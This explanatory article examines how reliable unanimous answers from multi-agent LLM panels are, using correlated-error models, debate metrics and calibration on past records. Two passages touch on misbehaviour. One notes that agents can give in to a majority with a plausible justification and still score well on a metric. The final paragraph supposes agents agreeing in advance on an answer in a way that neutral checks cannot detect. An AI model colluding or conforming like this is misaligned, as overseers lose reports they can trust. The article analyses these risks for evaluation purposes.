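Someone who judged reliability by whether reruns agree would have picked the autocratic or the avoidant chair, which reached nearly opposite decisions. They were consistent mostly because each gave the same ruling in almost every case. If a chair picks one option 93% of the time regardless of the case, three runs will all match about 80% of the time.

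One patient, a 75-year-old man with a worsening gait, had symptoms that could have come from his neck or from fluid on the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs, which rightly suggested that the case was hard. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, surgeons did that operation, but the man's gait kept getting worse, and they later put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

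"Biased" here means shifted away from the decisions of a chair without a persona. Bai and colleagues did not grade decisions as right or wrong, and even the avoidant chair still intended surgery in 88% of runs, so the personas mainly changed the timing. Even so, it is better to count votes when a count is enough. Otherwise, the chair's prompt should leave out personality, and whoever runs the panel should rerun the chair on the same record with different instructions and report how often the verdict changes.

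### Judging a discussion when nobody knows the answer

Some panels debate questions with no answer key, such as city planning or policy. For these, *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues at Virginia Tech, 2026) proposes four measures of the discussion itself. Agents state a position from −2 to +2 in each round, and another model scores their reasoning from 0 to 1.

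| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Average change of position per round, weighted by the reasoning score |
| Responsiveness | How often an agent moves closer to the others' average, weighted the same way |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 − H/log A, where A is the number of agents and H is the entropy (evenness) of their shares of influence |
| Balance | 1 − (largest fall in disagreement in one round / total fall), reduced if disagreement swings up and down |

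An agent gains influence when others move towards its earlier position. The asymmetry in influence among three agents is 0 if they have equal shares, 0.42 if one has 80% and the others 10% each, and 1 if one has all of it.

To illustrate balance, suppose the spread of positions (their standard deviation) falls from 1.5 in the first round to 0.3 in the fourth. If it falls by 0.4 from each round to the next, balance is 0.67. If it falls by 1.1 after the first exchange and hardly changes again, balance is 0.08. Both discussions end with the same amount of agreement, but the second looks much more like a collapse.

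People who compared pairs of transcripts preferred the one with the better combined score 70% to 75% of the time. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their preference only 51% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. Pitre and colleagues also ran discussions of 100 exam questions with known answers. When the first majority was wrong, discussions with high scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores.

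That last result is partly built into the measure, because a group can recover from a wrong majority only if agents change position, and changing position raises the engagement score. The problem with responsiveness is more serious, because an agent that gives in to the majority and writes a plausible justification will score well on it. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures. The measures are better for spotting a dominant agent or a sudden collapse than for certifying that a discussion went well.

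### Signs that a panel has failed

The clearest sign that a panel's agreement carries no information is that its unanimous verdicts on test questions with known answers are right no more often than its split ones. One question set in the *Minority Sentinel* debates offers only two options, so three agents must either agree or split two to one. The published totals imply that the majority was right on 86% of the split questions and the panel was right on 84% of the unanimous ones, so unanimity after those debates was no reason for extra confidence.

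Other signs don't need an answer key:

- Disagreement vanishes after one exchange, whatever the difficulty of the question.
- Agents switch after reading messages that contain no new fact and point out no specific error.
- The final answer is almost always the one that most members gave at first.
- Changing a label, the speaking order or the chair's persona changes the verdict.
- Facts or objections from the first answers are missing from the final report, and nobody has rebutted them.

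## Putting a number on a unanimous answer

Suppose five AI systems answer a yes-or-no question and all say "yes". Each is right 75% of the time on questions like this one, whichever answer is true, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the systems are conditionally independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by 75/25 = 3. Five of them give odds of 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or a 99.6% chance that "yes" is correct, which is much too high for most real panels.

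### The shared-draw model

One simple way to allow for dependence is to assume that all five systems give one common answer on a share c of questions and answer independently on the rest. The common answer is right 75% of the time. It might come from a web page they all read or a misconception they all picked up in training. The statistician Luceño proposed this model in 1995, and Diniz, Tutia and Leite (2010), in *Bayesian analysis of a correlated binomial model*, used it for soybean plants that share a pot.

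The share c equals the error correlation. If each system is wrong with probability q, two systems are both wrong with probability cq + (1 − c)q². Subtracting q², the probability if their errors were independent, leaves cq(1 − q). The correlation formula then divides this by q(1 − q), which gives c.

This means that a measured correlation can go straight into the model. With 0.39, the figure for Kohli's nine judges, the calculation is:

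all five right: 0.39 × 0.75 + 0.61 × 0.75⁵ = 43.7%

all five wrong: 0.39 × 0.25 + 0.61 × 0.25⁵ = 9.8%

A unanimous answer is therefore right in 43.7 / (43.7 + 9.8) = 81.7% of cases. With a correlation of 0.95, which is typical after a long debate, it is right 75.3% of the time, barely better than asking one system.

Under this model, if one of the five had said "no", the other four would be more likely to be right, because a dissent rules out a common answer. The odds in their favor would be 3⁴/3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. Adding more systems can also make unanimity less convincing. At a correlation of 0.39, a unanimous answer is 84% likely to be right with three systems but only 78% with nine, since nine systems rarely all agree unless they share an answer.

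*Too good to be true* (2016) finds the same effect in police line-ups. If just one line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three.

### Why correlation doesn't settle the figure

Correlation describes pairs of systems, but a unanimous answer depends on all five. *Unanimously Bullish* points out that even with three voters, the pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three are right.

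The beta-binomial model gives a different result for the same panel. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty. Each question has its own probability θ that a system gets it right, and the systems answer independently once θ is fixed. The values of θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. These follow from the average accuracy p and the correlation c:

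p = α / (α + β)

c = 1 / (α + β + 1)

For p = 0.75 and c = 0.39, α is about 1.17 and β about 0.39. The probability that all five systems are right is then

α(α + 1)(α + 2)(α + 3)(α + 4) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 3)(s + 4)], where s = α + β

which is 48.1%. Putting β in place of α in the top line gives the probability that all five are wrong, 5.3%. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 90% of the time.

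The full distributions show where the two models differ:

| Systems that are wrong | Shared draw | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 48.1% |
| One | 24.1% | 18.2% |
| Two | 16.1% | 12.1% |
| Three | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Four | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| All five | 9.8% | 5.3% |

In the shared-draw model, all five systems always make a common mistake together, whereas in the beta-binomial model often only three or four make it. Even on a question that each system has a 70% chance of getting wrong, all five miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The rest of the time the vote is split, which warns the user. The two panels are unanimous on almost the same share of questions (53.5% and 53.4%), so you couldn't tell which model fits a panel by counting how often it agrees.

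The choice of model matters most at moderate correlations:

| Error correlation | Unanimous answer right, shared draw | Unanimous answer right, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| 0.2 | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.39 | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.6 | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| 0.95 | 75.3% | 76.0% |

A third model, the version of the opinion-leader model analysed in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), gives almost the same answer as the beta-binomial. The leader doesn't vote, and each voter follows the leader with some fixed probability. Karge proves that if everyone is equally accurate, the correlation between two voters is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.39 therefore means that each voter follows the leader 62% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right in 90.6% of cases. Each voter decides separately whether to follow, so the five often don't all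 follow a mistaken leader.

For systems that answer separately, the evidence favours the beta-binomial model. Given the average accuracy and correlation of Kohli's judges, it predicts that all nine would be right on 288 of the 1,000 items and all wrong on 47. The shared-draw model predicts 282 and 127. The actual numbers were 290 and 51.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, tested the beta-binomial on repeated answers from a single model. They took 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems from three small models, and calculated how often the majority should be right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula for independent votes predicted 100%, but the majority was right only 81.9% of the time. The beta-binomial came within 1.5 points for all three models. When the researchers fitted it to four answers per problem on half of the problems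 and tested it on the other half, it missed by 3.3 to 4.8 points. The formula for independent votes missed by 18 to 24 points.

The shared-draw model fits better when a single source may have determined every answer, as when all five systems read the same page. If the user can't tell which situation applies, a range of 82% to 90% reflects that uncertainty better than either figure alone.

### A unanimous answer that began as a split

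Suppose the log shows that the five systems first answered separately and split three to two for "yes". They then discussed the question, and the two dissenters changed their answers.

If nobody brought new evidence, the first answers are still the only evidence. The two "no" answers cancel two of the "yes" answers and leave odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Entering five "yes" votes into any of the formulas above would count the two that switched as if they had reached "yes" on their own.

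This assumes that dissenters give in about as readily when the majority is wrong as when it is right. Data from Batra and colleagues on groups of three that began split two to one and ended unanimous provide some support for this. With Qwen, the original majority prevailed in 76% of the groups that ended right and 76% of those that ended wrong. With Gemma, the figures were 82% and 84%. With Llama, they were 64% and 80%, so settling on the original majority's answer was weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

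The 75% may still be too high, because a split suggests that the question is hard. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.39, a three-to-two majority is right only 57% of the time. When Kohli's judges split five to four, the majority was right on only 47% of the items, although the average judge was right on 68% of all items. There were three possible labels, so sometimes both camps were wrong. In the debates Batra and colleagues extended to twelve rounds, groups that started divided ended unanimously wrong on 40% to 57% of questions with a reference answer, depending on the model. These percentages are rough because there were only about 45 groups per model.

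A new reason that the user can check can raise the probability much further. Suppose one agent found a document during the discussion that seems to settle the question, and the user opens it and confirms that it says what the agent claimed. If such a reason would turn up and pass the check 60% of the time when "yes" is correct, but only 5% of the time when it isn't, its likelihood ratio is 12. That raises the odds from 3:1 to 36:1, or a probability of 97%. The more pessimistic starting estimate of 57% rises to 94%.

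The two agents that switched after reading the document add no evidence, because the user has already counted the document itself. If the document doesn't say what the agent claimed, the user's estimate returns to about 75%, or slightly lower, because a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to have a good reason behind it.

When the user can't check the reason, the switches are the only new evidence. If the agents are as easily persuaded as the one in the earlier example, whose change of mind had a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the probability rises only from 75% to 80%. If the two agents are copies of one model, the user should apply that ratio once, not twice.

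### Calibration on past unanimous answers

All of these models use an assumed pattern of mistakes in place of the panel's real one. A better approach is to collect past questions of the same kind, keep those the panel answered unanimously, and measure how often those answers were correct. The result includes the effects of shared training, copying and question difficulty, without the need to separate them.

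Suppose the panel gave 200 unanimous answers and 24 were wrong. The estimate is 176/200 = 88%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 4.5 percentage points

so the true figure is probably between 83.5% and 92.5%. With only 50 past answers, the margin would be about 9 points. Halving it from 4.5 would take 800 answers. The formula also assumes that the questions are separate cases. Two hundred variations on ten questions would tell the user much less.

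The past answers should come from the same procedure as the new one. If the panel discusses questions before answering, the user should also sort the record by how the first votes fell. The 200 answers might break down like this:

| First answers | Unanimous final answers | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already unanimous | 150 | 9 | 94% |
| Split | 50 | 15 | 70% |

For the question that began three to two, the relevant figure is 70%, with a margin of 13 points, and not the overall 88%.

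A record can also cover partial agreement. *FORUM* (2026) reports one for groups of three models that were given a picture and a phrase and had to find the object the phrase described. An answer was right 31% of the time when only one model gave it, 60% when two did, and 85% when all three did.

Estimating a panel's errors from the pattern of its votes, without an answer key, can give too low a figure. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested this with repeated judgments in 42 settings by comparing the estimates with human labels. A model that treated the judgments as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42. The beta-binomial model, which allows judgments to be correlated, did better but still underestimated it in 26. Checking even a few dozen answers is therefore worthwhile.

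### When the record misleads

A track record on one kind of question may not hold for another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to flag the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It rated a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

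The mix of questions also affects how reliable a unanimous answer is, even if the panel doesn't change. Suppose a panel unanimously approves 80% of sound code submissions and 10% of faulty ones. If half of the submissions are sound, 89% of the approved ones will be sound. If only a fifth are sound, that share drops to 67%.

The trading signals in *Unanimously Bullish* show how much outside conditions can affect a record. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all said "buy", the stock rose 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall. But the stocks in the study rose 53.2% and 61.9% of the time in those conditions whatever the models said. Most of the apparent success came from the market, and the models almost always said "buy". A user should therefore compare the panel's record with the score it would have got by giving the same answer every time. It also helps to keep separate records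 for unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no".

A change of model or prompt requires a new record. In Ding's tests, highly consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time for the full-size GPT-4.1 but only 36% for GPT-4.1 mini, so a user who upgraded from mini and kept the old record would have been too confident. In another comparison, asking mini to reason step by step lowered that error rate from 39% to 28%. The number of members also matters. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested committees of one to six models that accepted a database query only if all members approved. The larger committees let through fewer bad queries but also rejected more good ones.

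The record is least useful when the agents have a stake in the answer. If the panel is unanimous on half of all neutral questions, a one in ten chance that the agents agreed in advance to answer "yes" lowers the probability that "yes" is correct from 88% to 76%. Asking more neutral questions would not reveal such an agreement.
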